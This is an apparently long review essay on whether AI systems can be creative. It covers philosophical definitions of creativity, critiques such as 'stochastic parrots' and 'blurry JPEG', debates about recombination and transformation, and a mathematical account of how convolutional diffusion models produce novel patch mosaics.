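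An ability can't be seen directly, so the account needs evidence of it. Pearson and colleagues ask for grounds, which may vary with the context, for expecting more work of comparable novelty and value. Repeated success is the most obvious ground, but variation that isn't random could also serve. A cartoonist's drawings differ in ways that suit their subjects, whereas the differences between a kaleidoscope's patterns have no point, even if the patterns are new and pretty. It also helps if the maker responds to requests, if somebody designed the system to do this kind of work, or if the maker stated an intention and then carried it out.

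Intention is therefore one kind of evidence for creativity rather than part of its definition. A painter who announces a plan and carries it out probably wasn't just lucky, so asking about intentions has been a good way to detect accidents. But other evidence can also rule out luck, just as a driving test can show that someone can drive without examining their state of mind. Stated intentions are particularly weak evidence with language models. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 why it had written its poem as it did, it said it had chosen an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB.

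Repeated success can't be strictly necessary, or the account would exclude the author of a single great book, such as Emily Brontë, who published one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, and died a year later. But Pearson and colleagues say that consistency is more than a matter of frequency, and that potential consistency can be enough. Brontë's early death therefore doesn't exclude her if there were good grounds for expecting more work as good. A long novel by itself provides far more such grounds than a single haiku, because its author has to get thousands of things right and can't do that by accident.

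One-hit wonders fare worse on this account. Pearson and colleagues take the scornful label as a sign that people already expect consistency from creative artists. But suppose a songwriter spends a year on one superb song and could never write another. The song still seems creative, and it certainly isn't an accident like spilled paint. A defender could say that the songwriter had the ability that year and then lost it, but any single success could be explained that way, which makes the ability harder to test.

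The definition, as *Creativity in the Age of AI* words it, also has a gap. Suppose that Jackson Pollock, rather than a clumsy visitor, trips over the paints. Pollock can consistently produce new and valuable pictures, and this one came from him, so it meets every condition even though it is the same accident. The natural fix is to require that the picture come from an exercise of that ability. But it is hard to say when a person is exercising an ability without mentioning what they are trying to do, so the definition may still depend on intention, at least for people.

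### What the word is for

Pearson and colleagues defend their definition by asking what purpose the word "creative" serves. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. It holds that we have a reason to change a concept if the change would help it do its job. Pearson and colleagues think the main job of "creative" is to help people find and encourage sources of new and valuable things. Promotions, funding and sales often go to people and products judged creative. The agency condition used to help, because it stopped patrons from wasting a stipend on a painter whose one good picture came from an accidental spill. It also counted against sacrificing an ox to the muses after a discovery, as Pythagoras supposedly did. They think generative models have changed this, because money spent on them brings more new and valuable work even though the models intend nothing.

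Supporters of this view also argue that the agency condition encourages a bias, since people rate the same work lower when told that a machine made it. But supporters measure this bias against the ratings people give when they know nothing about the maker. Those ratings are the right baseline only if the maker is irrelevant, which defenders of the agency condition deny.

The larger doubt is whether the main purpose of the word "creative" is to encourage useful sources. Investors can find a promising source of new drugs or apple varieties without deciding whether it is creative, and "productive" would suit them just as well. If people also use "creative" to credit somebody with an achievement, the new definition leaves out that use.

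Pearson and colleagues compromise by keeping the agency condition where it still serves a purpose. Psychologists who study human creativity need to exclude answers written by chatbots, and courts need someone to hold responsible for an ingenious fraud. Some works are also valuable only if they are sincere. Many people would object to a love letter from ChatGPT for the same reason they would object to one ghostwritten by Cyrano de Bergerac. A cure for cancer, by contrast, would be just as valuable if it came from a language model.

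This exception may be larger than it looks, because Pearson and colleagues extend it to some high art, such as van Gogh's, which people value partly because it conveys how a real person saw and struggled with the world. Many readers want the same from fiction. By that reasoning, the OpenAI story about grief might not count as creative while a machine's chip design did, and the ability account would do little to settle the argument about literature.

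### Snowflakes and dinosaurs

Gaut argued that if a disposition to produce new and valuable things were enough, oysters and trees would be creative. Pearson and colleagues accept that natural processes can be creative. They propose using "creative" to express endorsement, which can apply to anything, and reserving praise for human agents.

Snow is a harder case for the ability account than the oyster, since one pearl is much like another. Stokes and Paul, as Langland-Hassan quotes them, deny that water is creative when it freezes into a unique and intricate snowflake. Yet a cloud makes billions of snowflakes, each slightly different and many of them beautiful. On the ability account, either the cloud is creative or the differences between flakes are too slight to count as new. The second answer is more plausible, but it requires a standard for how much novelty is enough, which the account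 doesn't provide.

Currie and Turner have a better candidate, evolution. The ceratopsids, the dinosaur group that includes *Triceratops*, evolved a wide variety of horns and frills on one basic skull. Currie and Turner find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in evolution. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Populations explore a range of possible bodies, moving towards those that do best in their surroundings. Occasionally a change opens up possibilities that did not exist before, as when the first many-celled organisms allowed much larger bodies to evolve.

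Currie and Turner argue that evolution as a whole is sensitive to its circumstances, even though mutation is as random as spilled paint, because selection favours the variants that suit the environment. Much the same is true of a language model, which picks tokens partly at random but from probabilities that training has shaped.

From this they build an "evolutionary flair" that requires neither purpose nor understanding. A process has it if it works in Boden's ways, is sensitive to context, produces results that are hard to predict, and makes people want to know how they came about. The last requirement depends more on the audience than on the process, and a sinkhole in a car park would meet it. Sensitivity to context matters most, because it separates evolution from the spill.

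Currie and Turner also borrow an argument from Gaut, who held that imagination is often a vehicle for creativity, something people use in being creative, but isn't essential to it. They say the same about purpose and understanding. The analogy shows only that this could be true, and defenders of the agency condition think purpose is essential. The stronger argument is that we lose little by calling evolution creative. Evolution doesn't deserve praise, but we can still find its products surprising, admire them and ask how they arose.

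Currie and Turner also offer a more radical account, on which a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention, especially when learning about the process deepens that attention. On this account, they say, the process that spilled the paint was creative, though nobody deserves praise for it. So were the volcanic forces that shaped a beautiful valley and, in the right circumstances, whatever formed a mud puddle. Their two accounts therefore disagree about the spilled paint, the accident that any account of creativity was supposed to explain. They acknowledge the tension, and would also accept treating intentional and non-intentional creativity as separate concepts.

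### Flair without an agent

Helliwell stays closer to Gaut and argues that a machine could meet nearly all of Gaut's requirements for flair without being an agent. Besides the argument about skill, Helliwell argues that image generators' pictures are not pure luck, because training determines what the generators do with their random input. And unlike a person painting by numbers, the generators don't apply rules that somebody else has fully specified.

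Helliwell's example of the ability to evaluate work in progress is the generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator that trains two neural networks against each other. One makes pictures, and the other scores each picture on how plausibly it could have come from the training data. The scores guide changes to the first network, so its pictures become steadily more convincing.

This example is weaker than it looks because engineers usually leave out the scoring network after training, so nothing evaluates the pictures the finished generator makes. The network also rewards resemblance to existing pictures, which is an odd way to judge an artist. Language models running in a loop fit the requirement better. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that such a system can evaluate its own result and either return it or try another approach. They compare this to Amabile's description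 of the creative process as a cycle of producing responses and evaluating them.

Understanding remains the hardest requirement. Gaut's doubts about computers drew on John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Helliwell replies that philosophers still dispute what the thought experiment proves, and that flair doesn't require understanding if skill is present. A fine actor may be unable to explain a performance, and great athletes don't always make great coaches. These examples show that people can have a skill without being able to explain it, but not that skill requires no understanding. A tennis player who can't describe her serve still knows what a point is and why she wants it.

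In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell argues that the reasons for requiring agency in creativity justify requiring only the pursuit of goals, not intentions. But *AI Creativity*, a short summary of the work on flair, adds that flair alone would not make AI creative, because a machine with flair might still lack originality or full agency.

### From how people talk to what creativity is

Pearson and colleagues also appeal to ordinary language. Besides counting "creative AI", they searched for "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" in Google's digitised books from 1900 to 2022 and in online news from 2010 to 2022. "AI creates" became clearly more common in both collections, and rose steeply in the books from about 2017. They conclude that writers have become more willing to attribute creativity to AI.

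The counts don't fully support that conclusion. "Creative AI" is ambiguous, and so is "AI creates", because "creates" often just means "causes". An article saying that AI creates jobs or confusion adds to the total. People also wrote far more about AI in 2022 than in 2012, so almost any phrase containing "AI" would have become more common. Showing a change of attitude would require measuring the share of sentences about AI that credit it with creativity, and that share could stay flat even if the phrase became a hundred times more frequent. Both searches also stop at 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss almost all the time in which most people have used a generative model.

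If better counts showed the same trend, they would undermine one defence of the agency condition, the claim that every competent speaker takes "creative" to imply an agent. Pearson and colleagues mostly claim no more than this, and they grant that some of the usage may be metaphorical or unreflective. Concluding that AI is creative would take a further step, because people can keep using an expression they don't believe literally, as they do when they say that the sun rises.

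Pearson and colleagues reply that creativity is a social concept, not a scientific kind, so a theory of it should roughly follow how people use the word. That is reasonable, but people can misapply a social concept by their own standards. Someone who calls a donor generous may take it back after learning that the money was stolen. Stokes and Paul expect something similar with AI images. They say most people will take these for expressions of creativity "at first". Counting phrases doesn't distinguish first impressions from considered judgements. Asking the same people before and after they learned how a model works would be more informative, because it would show whether they still used the word.

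### Doing something creative and being creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi offer a possible compromise by distinguishing functionalist creativity, which shows in the output, from ontological creativity, which depends on what lies behind the output. They attribute functionalist creativity to nature as well as to AI agents, since shells and landscapes can be new, valuable and surprising. They write that intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but that on the stricter philosophical definitions a system must also be sentient to be creative.

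They apply the functionalist test to single steps as well as to finished work. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots and still serve an ordinary stew. An AI agent can take an ingenious step towards a dull result, or reach a surprising result by routine steps. This distinction is useful when people disagree about a long piece of machine work, because one person may be judging the answer and another the steps that led to it.

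The division removes some disagreements. Someone who admires a model's proof and someone who denies that the model cared about it may have nothing left to argue about. But the division doesn't settle which kind of creativity the unqualified word "creative" should refer to, or which kind a literary prize should reward. Paul and Stokes could accept it and still insist that only the ontological kind is real creativity. Pearson and colleagues could accept it and answer that the functionalist kind is the one worth identifying.

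It also has no clear place for the ability account. A single result doesn't show an ability, because a lucky spill can look exactly like a skilled painting. The ability belongs to the maker, but the account doesn't require the maker to be conscious or to care.

The ontological side groups together things that a machine might acquire separately. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that current agents lack an interest in the task for its own sake, learning that carries over from one episode to the next, and intentions and a personality of their own. They think a lack of consciousness connects these gaps. But lasting learning is at least partly an engineering problem, and researchers can test for it. They have no comparable test for consciousness, so the stalemate that McClelland described still applies there. Anyone who says that models are not really creative therefore needs to say which of these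 missing things matters, because a later model might gain one and still lack the others.

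## Whether recombining existing material counts as creativity

Many critics would answer that a model has no material of its own, because people wrote everything it learned from and it can only rearrange what they wrote. However new the result looks, they would say, nothing in it originates with the model. This objection differs from the agency condition because it would stand even if the model had intentions, just as someone who intends to make a scrapbook from other people's photographs still hasn't taken any of them.

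### Parrots and photocopiers

The best-known version of the objection comes from a paper mostly about other things, such as the biases that models absorb from the web. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argue that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. It also has no reader in mind, whereas people in conversation constantly guess what the other person believes and intends. Readers make the same guesses about a machine's text, and so supply the coherence they find in it. Moody (2025), in *Beyond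 Stochastic Parrots*, explains what this view implies for creativity, namely that models would have no agency and could not produce anything surprising.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compared ChatGPT to a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company noticed that their copier was changing floor plans. The original showed rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for regions that looked alike and reused it. Chiang thinks ChatGPT similarly holds a compressed copy of the web that has lost much of the detail, and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Compression programs often fill gaps by interpolation, which means estimating what is missing from what lies on either side. When ChatGPT describes losing a sock in the dryer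 in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it generates the text that would lie between the two. This rephrasing impresses people because a student who puts something into her own words has usually understood it.

Chiang (2024) argues in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt supplies only about a hundred of them. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices other writers made, which gives bland prose, or by imitating one writer, which gives derivative prose. Chiang compares a user who claims to draw inspiration from the training data to a student who submits a five-page quotation as her whole paper and explains that it is exactly what she wanted to say. Rewording the quotation until nobody could identify it would not change what she had done.

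The mathematician Jeremy Budd and the interviewer Tim Scarfe make the most technical case in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026). They point out that training rewards a model for predicting its training data, so a model that had memorised all of it would score best. Real models have too few parameters for that, so they compress the data. On their account, the models' output is new only because they fail at the plagiarism that training rewards. Similarly, someone who tried to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory would make mistakes, and so would technically have written a new book.

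Some of these comparisons are misleading. A program using a language model picks individual words rather than averaging them. If the model gives "slate" a probability of 60 per cent and "porridge" 10, the program may write either word, but never something in between. Prose made of common choices may well be bland, but how often the program makes them depends on its training and settings. The blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offers an alternative to the photocopier comparison. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In this account, training removes the randomness, much as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generation adds fresh randomness. On this view, a model stores something more like a recipe for a certain kind of text than a smudged copy of particular texts.

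Chiang points out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which can then do sums that were never in the file. He thought GPT-3, an early model behind ChatGPT, had not worked out those rules, because it answered only about ten per cent of problems with five-digit numbers correctly. Current models do such sums easily. So calling a model a compressed copy does not settle whether it has stored fragments or rules. Chiang also said that if models produced text good enough to train their successors, this would show the analogy no longer held. Developers now routinely train models on machine-written text, but they usually filter it first, so the new model learns from only a selection of what the old one wrote.

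The argument about missing the target has a different weakness. Genes also reach the next generation by copying, and every mutation is a failure to copy, but the horns and frills of Currie and Turner's dinosaurs are still new. We can't tell how large or valuable a difference is from how it arose. The argument also leaves out reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward imitation.

### Human recombination

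The most common reply is that people do the same. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume wrote that the mind's creative power amounts to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience provide. Someone who has seen gold and a mountain, for example, can imagine a golden mountain. Hume admitted one exception, in which the mind supplies a simple idea it has never received. Someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably picture the missing shade from its neighbours. This exception is interpolation, which Chiang associates with photocopiers.

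If the materials already exist, the creativity must lie in what people do with them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described in 1908 how he drank black coffee one evening, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had proved the existence of a new class of functions. Poincaré thought that anyone could combine known mathematical facts, but that most combinations were worthless. He saw invention as avoiding the useless ones, and thought the best combinations often joined facts from distant fields. The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed in 1962 that the more remote the elements of a useful combination, the more creative the thinking behind it. People taking Mednick's test look for a word that links others, such as "rat", "blue" and "cottage" (the answer is "cheese"). Arthur Koestler's 1964 book *The Act of Creation* called the joining of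 two normally separate frames of thought "bisociation". One of Koestler's examples is Gutenberg, who watched a wine press at work, connected it with the stamping of seals, and arrived at the printing press.

Much of the evidence for this tradition consists of famous people's reports about their own minds. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard collected such reports in the 1940s, including a letter in which Einstein called "combinatory play" the essential feature of productive thought. People don't always know how they think, and those who had great ideas may remember the process as tidier than it was. Einstein also told Hadamard that he was combining images and muscular sensations, and that words came later. A critic could reasonably cite this as a difference between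 Einstein and language models. The reports make it hard to hold that recombination excludes creativity, but they don't show that models recombine as Einstein did.

For Boden, a combination has a point if there is an intelligible link between its two ideas. For example, sleep restores a tired person as knitting repairs a frayed sleeve. Some combinations also have properties that their parts lacked. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish blending, which merges two ideas into a third, from association, which links distant ideas, and analogy, which carries a structure from one subject to another. A cyborg, for example, is a blend of an organism and a machine, and a writer can ask questions about it that don't arise for either.

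Budd and Scarfe call combination "quasi-creativity" at best, because it only arranges existing ideas in a new way. By that standard, the printing press would be at best quasi-creative, since it combined a wine press and a seal. They could reply that Gutenberg understood both devices, because they distinguish work inspired by material its maker understood from derivative work pieced together without understanding. But then they object to recombination only as a sign that understanding is missing.

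They illustrate the difference with Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among variants drawn by neural networks. One line of choices led to a skull. In the network that drew it, changing one parameter could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. When the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley trained the same kind of network directly on a Picbreeder image, it produced an almost identical picture but lacked this orderly internal structure. Two systems can therefore produce the same picture when only one has captured how its parts fit together. Budd and Scarfe infer that a derivative system will fail when it has nothing similar to copy. Small networks that each draw one picture provide little evidence about large language models, but the prediction is useful because researchers can test it.

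### How large the parts are

How serious it is to say that a model "only rearranges" existing material depends on what it rearranges. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they include every 20-token sentence that anyone has written or will write with that vocabulary. Even a newly coined word usually appears there, spelled out in smaller pieces. Everyone who writes a sentence is therefore arranging known tokens. At the level of tokens, the charge applies to Shakespeare too, so it can't count against a model. The creative work lies in selecting one sequence from the 10^94, much as Poincaré said of mathematics.

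Now suppose that the parts are passages of ten tokens, taken from training data of ten trillion tokens. At most one such passage starts at each token, so there are at most 10^13 passages, and joining them in pairs gives at most 10^26 sentences. That is only one in 10^68 of the sequences on the first list. Most of the excluded sequences are gibberish, so the count alone doesn't show how much good writing would be out of reach. But the charge is no longer true by definition, and anyone with access to the training data can test it by searching for the two halves of a model's sentence. If the parts are whole sentences or paragraphs, the charge is one of copying.

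Bender and colleagues describe a language model as stitching together "sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, but they don't say how long the sequences are. If they are single words, the description also applies to human writers, but if they are paragraphs, it counts against the model's creativity, and searching the training data could confirm or refute it. People who repeat the phrase seldom say which they mean.

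Defenders of machines can make the same mistake in reverse. Hume's basic parts are single sensations, so his claim about people is nearly as easy to satisfy as the claim about tokens. Defenders therefore can't use it to excuse a model that reproduces somebody's paragraph.

Language models may also recombine patterns of a few words, which are longer than single tokens but shorter than whole passages. Budd and Scarfe discuss an experiment in which Timothy Nguyen compared language models with just under 400 simple rules, each of which predicts the next token by matching recent tokens against the training data. A small model trained on children's stories made the same prediction as one of the rules 78 per cent of the time, and a larger one trained on Wikipedia did so 68 per cent of the time. Budd and Scarfe point out that, although this makes the models sound like parrots, finding a rule that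 fits each prediction doesn't explain why the model followed that rule and not another. They add that a writer who could depart from the rules' suggestions only once in every five words could still, with some effort, produce a creative story.

A critic can accept all this and still object that a model's taste is borrowed along with its materials. Poincaré chose among combinations by a feeling for mathematical beauty, while a model's probabilities come from other people's choices. This objection is stronger than the one about rearranging, and it fits the first stage of training well. But people also learn their taste from others, and later training can add a standard that isn't in the text, such as whether a proof is valid. Users do some of the selecting too. Chiang describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at the 20 in an exhibition.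 Chiang is willing to call someone who works with that much control an artist.

### What "only recombination" can mean

People who say that a model only recombines may mean that it copies existing work, that it never goes beyond existing styles and concepts, or that it has no experience of its own to draw on. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

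A search of the training data can refute the claim that a model's output copies exact wording, but it would miss a thorough paraphrase like that of Chiang's student. The clearest counterexample to the claim of copying would be a correct answer to a question nobody had answered, such as a proof of an open conjecture, because the model would have had no earlier answer to reword. The proof might still use only familiar methods, so it wouldn't refute the claim about styles and concepts.

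A strong version of that claim is that models learn only which words tend to appear near which others. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) comes close to this view, describing a model's output as "driven solely by data correlations". On this account, a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often come next.

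Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the strong version with invented languages. They gave the models each language's rules but no example sentences, and chose rare or unheard-of features so that familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong answer. A system that had learned only such patterns should have failed. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five model set-ups. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models included GPT-4o and a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, both weak by current standards.

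This is good evidence against the strong version. Zimmerman and colleagues say it proves that some abstraction occurs, not that models understand language as people do. It also doesn't rule out a weaker version, because the researchers invented the rules and the models only applied them. A model might follow any strange rule it was given and never think of one itself. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that models which write out their reasoning gain information from their own words, unlike parrots. Such a model can reach a conclusion that was not in the prompt, but it may still use only familiar ideas to do so.

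The claim that a model has no experience of its own is about where its text came from, so no text could refute it. If "experience" means finding things out through one's own activity, some systems already have it. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself without studying any human games. Budd and Scarfe, who are highly critical of language models, say that AlphaGo Zero can't just be recombining existing ideas because nobody gave it any. A language model that runs a program and reads the error message learns something in the same way, on a small scale. If "experience" means felt experience, there is no accepted test, and the question returns to the unresolved dispute over consciousness.

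Chiang has the felt kind in mind. He accepts that people are seldom original but considers this irrelevant. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry", and a sincere apology is still worth having. He thinks a novel is new because it comes from its author's particular life. This is a persuasive account of why people value apologies and many novels. But it means that recombination isn't the problem, since a sincere apology can consist entirely of second-hand words. The objection to a machine's apology is that nobody is sorry, which depends on the agency condition or something close to it. This objection applies better to a story about grief than to a proof.

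### Transformation as the fallback

A critic may accept that models can produce new combinations and explore a style, but still deny that they can change the rules. Franceschelli and Musolesi put this in terms of the examples a model has seen. If the examples were points along a line, interpolation would find a new point between two of them, extrapolation would find one past the end, and "hyperpolation" would find one off the line, in a dimension the examples don't cover. Franceschelli and Musolesi credit AI agents with only the first two. GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, which they counted as closer to extrapolation.

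Their main reason, again that agents run on probabilistic models of human language, doesn't rule out hyperpolation. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it can produce any sequence of tokens, including a description of a geometry nobody has thought of, unless the program cuts off unlikely tokens. Kekulé, too, announced the benzene ring in words and symbols that chemists already had. Hyperpolation in practice depends on whether a model makes such sequences likely enough for anyone to find, which only experiments can show.

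*Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) follows Boden in treating transformation as a change to a field's "enabling constraints", the assumptions that determine what makes sense in it. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure for language models. It separates a problem P, the requirements H that any answer must meet, and the rules R that people have only assumed. An ordinary search draws a solution s with probability p(s | P, H, R). A transformational search first draws a new set of rules R′, with probability p(R′ | P, H, R), and then a solution under those rules, with probability p(s | P, H, R′). In Kekulé's case, P would be the structure of benzene, H would include its six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, and R would include the assumption that carbon atoms form open chains. R′ would drop that assumption, which makes a ring possible. The procedure keeps a rule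 change only if it leaves the original task intact and opens up a meaningfully different set of solutions.

A language model does both steps through ordinary generation. If transformation is exploration at a higher level, as the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins proposed in 2006, it needs no special faculty. A model that can search among solutions may also be able to search among rules, though how well it does so remains an open question.

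Even with a definition, it is hard to tell whether somebody has changed a field's rules or only extended them. When mathematicians accepted the square root of minus one, they gave up the rule that no square is negative. But every old result about ordinary numbers remained true, so the change also looks like an extension. Boden compares small changes to roof extensions on village houses, which hardly alter the map, intermediate ones to building a new road, and deep ones to re-routing the motorway.

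*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) denies that a system by Hung and Choy was transformational, on the grounds that it recombined its users' inputs under fixed rules. That may be right about this system, but every program has fixed rules at some level, and presumably a brain does too, so the critic has to say which rules should have changed. Shahhosseini and colleagues found that transformation was still out of reach for methods of generating scientific ideas, but they assigned Boden's levels largely according to how each method works. They call these assignments conceptual, reflecting tendencies and not guaranteed outcomes, so their survey is weak evidence about what any particular output achieved.

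Requiring transformation for creativity would also exclude most human work. Boden, whom Budd and Scarfe quote, held that many creative achievements explore or slightly adjust a space without radically transforming it, and that Nobel Prizes reward ingenious problem-solving, not revolutions. Shakespeare wrote sonnets in a form that the Earl of Surrey had used decades earlier, and Bach didn't invent the fugue. But some old, simple programs might meet the requirement. Boden argued that a program Karl Sims built in 1991 was, on the face of it, transformational. She also observed that programs can easily transform their own rules by making random changes. Judging which results are worth keeping is harder, and in the image-making programs she described, a person did that.

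Franceschelli and Musolesi avoid this difficulty because they treat transformation as the highest form of creativity, not a requirement for it. On their view, a machine that never transformed anything could still be creative, as most novelists and chemists are. They suggest that researchers will probably recognise machine transformation only when it happens, for instance if an agent starts an unprecedented artistic style or derives a new non-Euclidean geometry. Even then, a critic could redefine the old conceptual space to include the new work and deny that the machine had transformed it. Critics could guard against this by writing down, before they see a machine's work, which rules they think it can't break.

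## How far model outputs depart from the training data

How far a machine's output differs from its training examples is easier to measure than whether it has changed a field's rules, which may always be a matter of judgement. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) shows how to calculate in advance which new pictures some small image generators will produce. The work began with the puzzle of why diffusion models produce new pictures at all, since a model that did exactly what its training rewards would never do so.

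### Why perfect training would give perfect copies

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a picture. For a fixed set of training pictures there is a best possible estimate, and it has a fairly simple formula. Let x be a noisy picture and y a training picture, each written as a list of pixel values. Let a measure how much of the original picture is left, from 1 for a clean picture down to 0 for pure static. To make a noisy example, engineers multiply y by √a and add random noise with variance 1 − a. The best direction in which to change x, known as the score, is then

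s(x) = Σ W(y | x) × (√a·y − x) / (1 − a),

where the sum runs over all the training pictures. Each term pulls x towards one of them, slightly dimmed. The weight W(y | x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of y and not of some other training picture. It is proportional to exp(−d² / 2(1 − a)), where d is the distance between x and √a·y. Closer pictures therefore pull harder, and their advantage grows as the noise falls.

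A picture with a single pixel shows the effect. Suppose the training set contains one black picture (−1) and one white one (+1), and the pixel is now at 0.2, a little lighter than mid-grey. When a is 0.1, and nearly everything is noise, white has a weight of about 54 per cent and black 46 per cent, so the two pulls almost cancel. When a is 0.9, the same pixel value gives white a weight of about 98 per cent. This pull also moves the pixel closer to white, which raises white's weight further.

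With full-sized pictures, the same feedback turns the whole image into a copy of a single training picture, so a perfectly trained model would just output a randomly chosen training picture.

Any originality must therefore come from falling short of the perfect score. Budd and Scarfe made much the same point about language models and plagiarism, as a criticism of the models. But a network could fall short in ways that produce only incoherent output. Kamb and Ganguli explain why some networks produce new pictures instead.

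### A mosaic of patches

Some image generators use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. This design restricts what the network can learn in two ways. The first is locality, meaning that the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output with it, so the network responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern occurs.

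Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score function a network can learn under these restrictions. With locality, each pixel has its own set of weights, computed by comparing only the window around it with the same window in each training picture. The top left corner can therefore come to match one training picture while the bottom right matches another. If the network is also equivariant, it has no information about where a window lies, so the formula compares the window with every window of the same size in every training picture.

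Suppose there are two training pictures, each made of four patches in a two-by-two grid. A perfectly trained model could output only those 2 pictures. A model restricted only by equivariance could also shift either picture one patch across, down or both, with the edges wrapping round, giving up to 8 outputs. A model restricted only by locality could fill each of the four places with the patch from the same place in either picture, giving up to 2⁴, or 16. With both restrictions, any of the eight patches can go in any of the four places, giving up to 8⁴, or 4,096. With a thousand such training pictures, the total would be about 256 trillion. The number of possible outputs grows because the restrictions limit how much information about each picture the network can use.

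These numbers are upper limits, because neighbouring patches have to be consistent with each other. In the full theory the windows overlap, with one centred on every pixel. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, each pixel of the finished picture has exactly the colour at the centre of the training window that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

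Their simplest example has one all-black and one all-white training picture, and uses three-by-three-pixel windows. Each pixel must match the majority of the nine pixels in its window. A lone white dot on a black background breaks this rule, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are black. A white stripe one pixel thick breaks it too. But a stripe two pixels thick obeys it, because each white pixel's window contains six white pixels and three black ones. The model can therefore produce a great many patterns of stripes and blobs, although its training set contains no shapes.

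To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two common types of convolutional network on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, and everyday objects and animals. They then gave the equations and each network the same starting static and compared the resulting pictures one by one using r², which is 1 when two sets of pixel values vary together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the best match on each of the four collections, they report a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96. Their figures for the separate networks are slightly lower, from 0.89 to 0.96.

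The theory takes only the size of the window from the trained networks. The window starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels across as the picture takes shape. A schedule of window sizes can't contain the content of any particular picture, so taking it from the networks does little to weaken the result. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that creativity "was automatic" once the equations included locality.

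The equations also reproduce the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. By the late stages, the windows are so small that one part of the picture becomes a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. People have long treated extra fingers and limbs as a sign that a machine made a picture, and in these models they have the same cause as the novelty.

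It is therefore close to literally true that these generators only recombine their training data, and the size of the parts is known. They do not merely copy whole pictures. Whether such mosaics count as creative depends on the arguments about recombination.

### Beyond small convolutional networks

Many image generators also contain attention layers, which violate the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of a picture influence each other. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unaltered equations with a network that had attention and found a median r² of 0.77 over 100 pictures. The formula for perfect copying scored 0.48 on the same pictures, so even a poor explanation can get a fair score. In many cases the network seemed to turn part of the mosaic that the equations predicted into a recognisable object and smooth the background behind it. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion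 Models* (2025) extends the theory to attention and predicts pictures that are consistent as a whole, not only from one patch to the next.

The theory does not cover large text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, which follow written prompts, train on far larger and more varied collections, and usually work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. It also does not cover language models that write one token after another. The claim that AI images are mosaics of training patches is therefore correct for some small networks but still a guess for the products most people use.

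*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to diffusion models whose data, like text, is made of elements that each take one of a fixed set of values. Noise replaces some values with random ones, and the model learns to restore the originals. The best local and equivariant model again compares each window with all the training windows, but it does so by counting the positions where the two differ. Each additional difference cuts a training window's weight by the same factor.

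Bechara and colleagues tested this on pictures, not text, and found that the formula fit less well for larger windows. With eight possible values per pixel, the network's most likely value for a pixel matched the formula's 92 per cent of the time for windows three pixels wide, but 82 per cent for windows seven pixels wide. There are about 134 million possible three-pixel-wide windows and more than 10^44 seven-pixel-wide ones. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the larger windows, so a network must often process windows that don't closely resemble any in its training data. It presumably does more with them than match patches, and the formula doesn't describe what it does.

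They also argue that creativity is "not a failure to learn the data" but a consequence of how the model works and how engineers built it. Kamb and Ganguli had written that originality must lie in failing to reach the training objective. The equations fit either description, since the network misses the perfect score but comes close to the best score that a local network can have. Budd and Scarfe's comparison with somebody misremembering *The Lord of the Rings* is less apt for these models, because their departures from the training pictures follow a rule that keeps neighbouring parts of the picture consistent.

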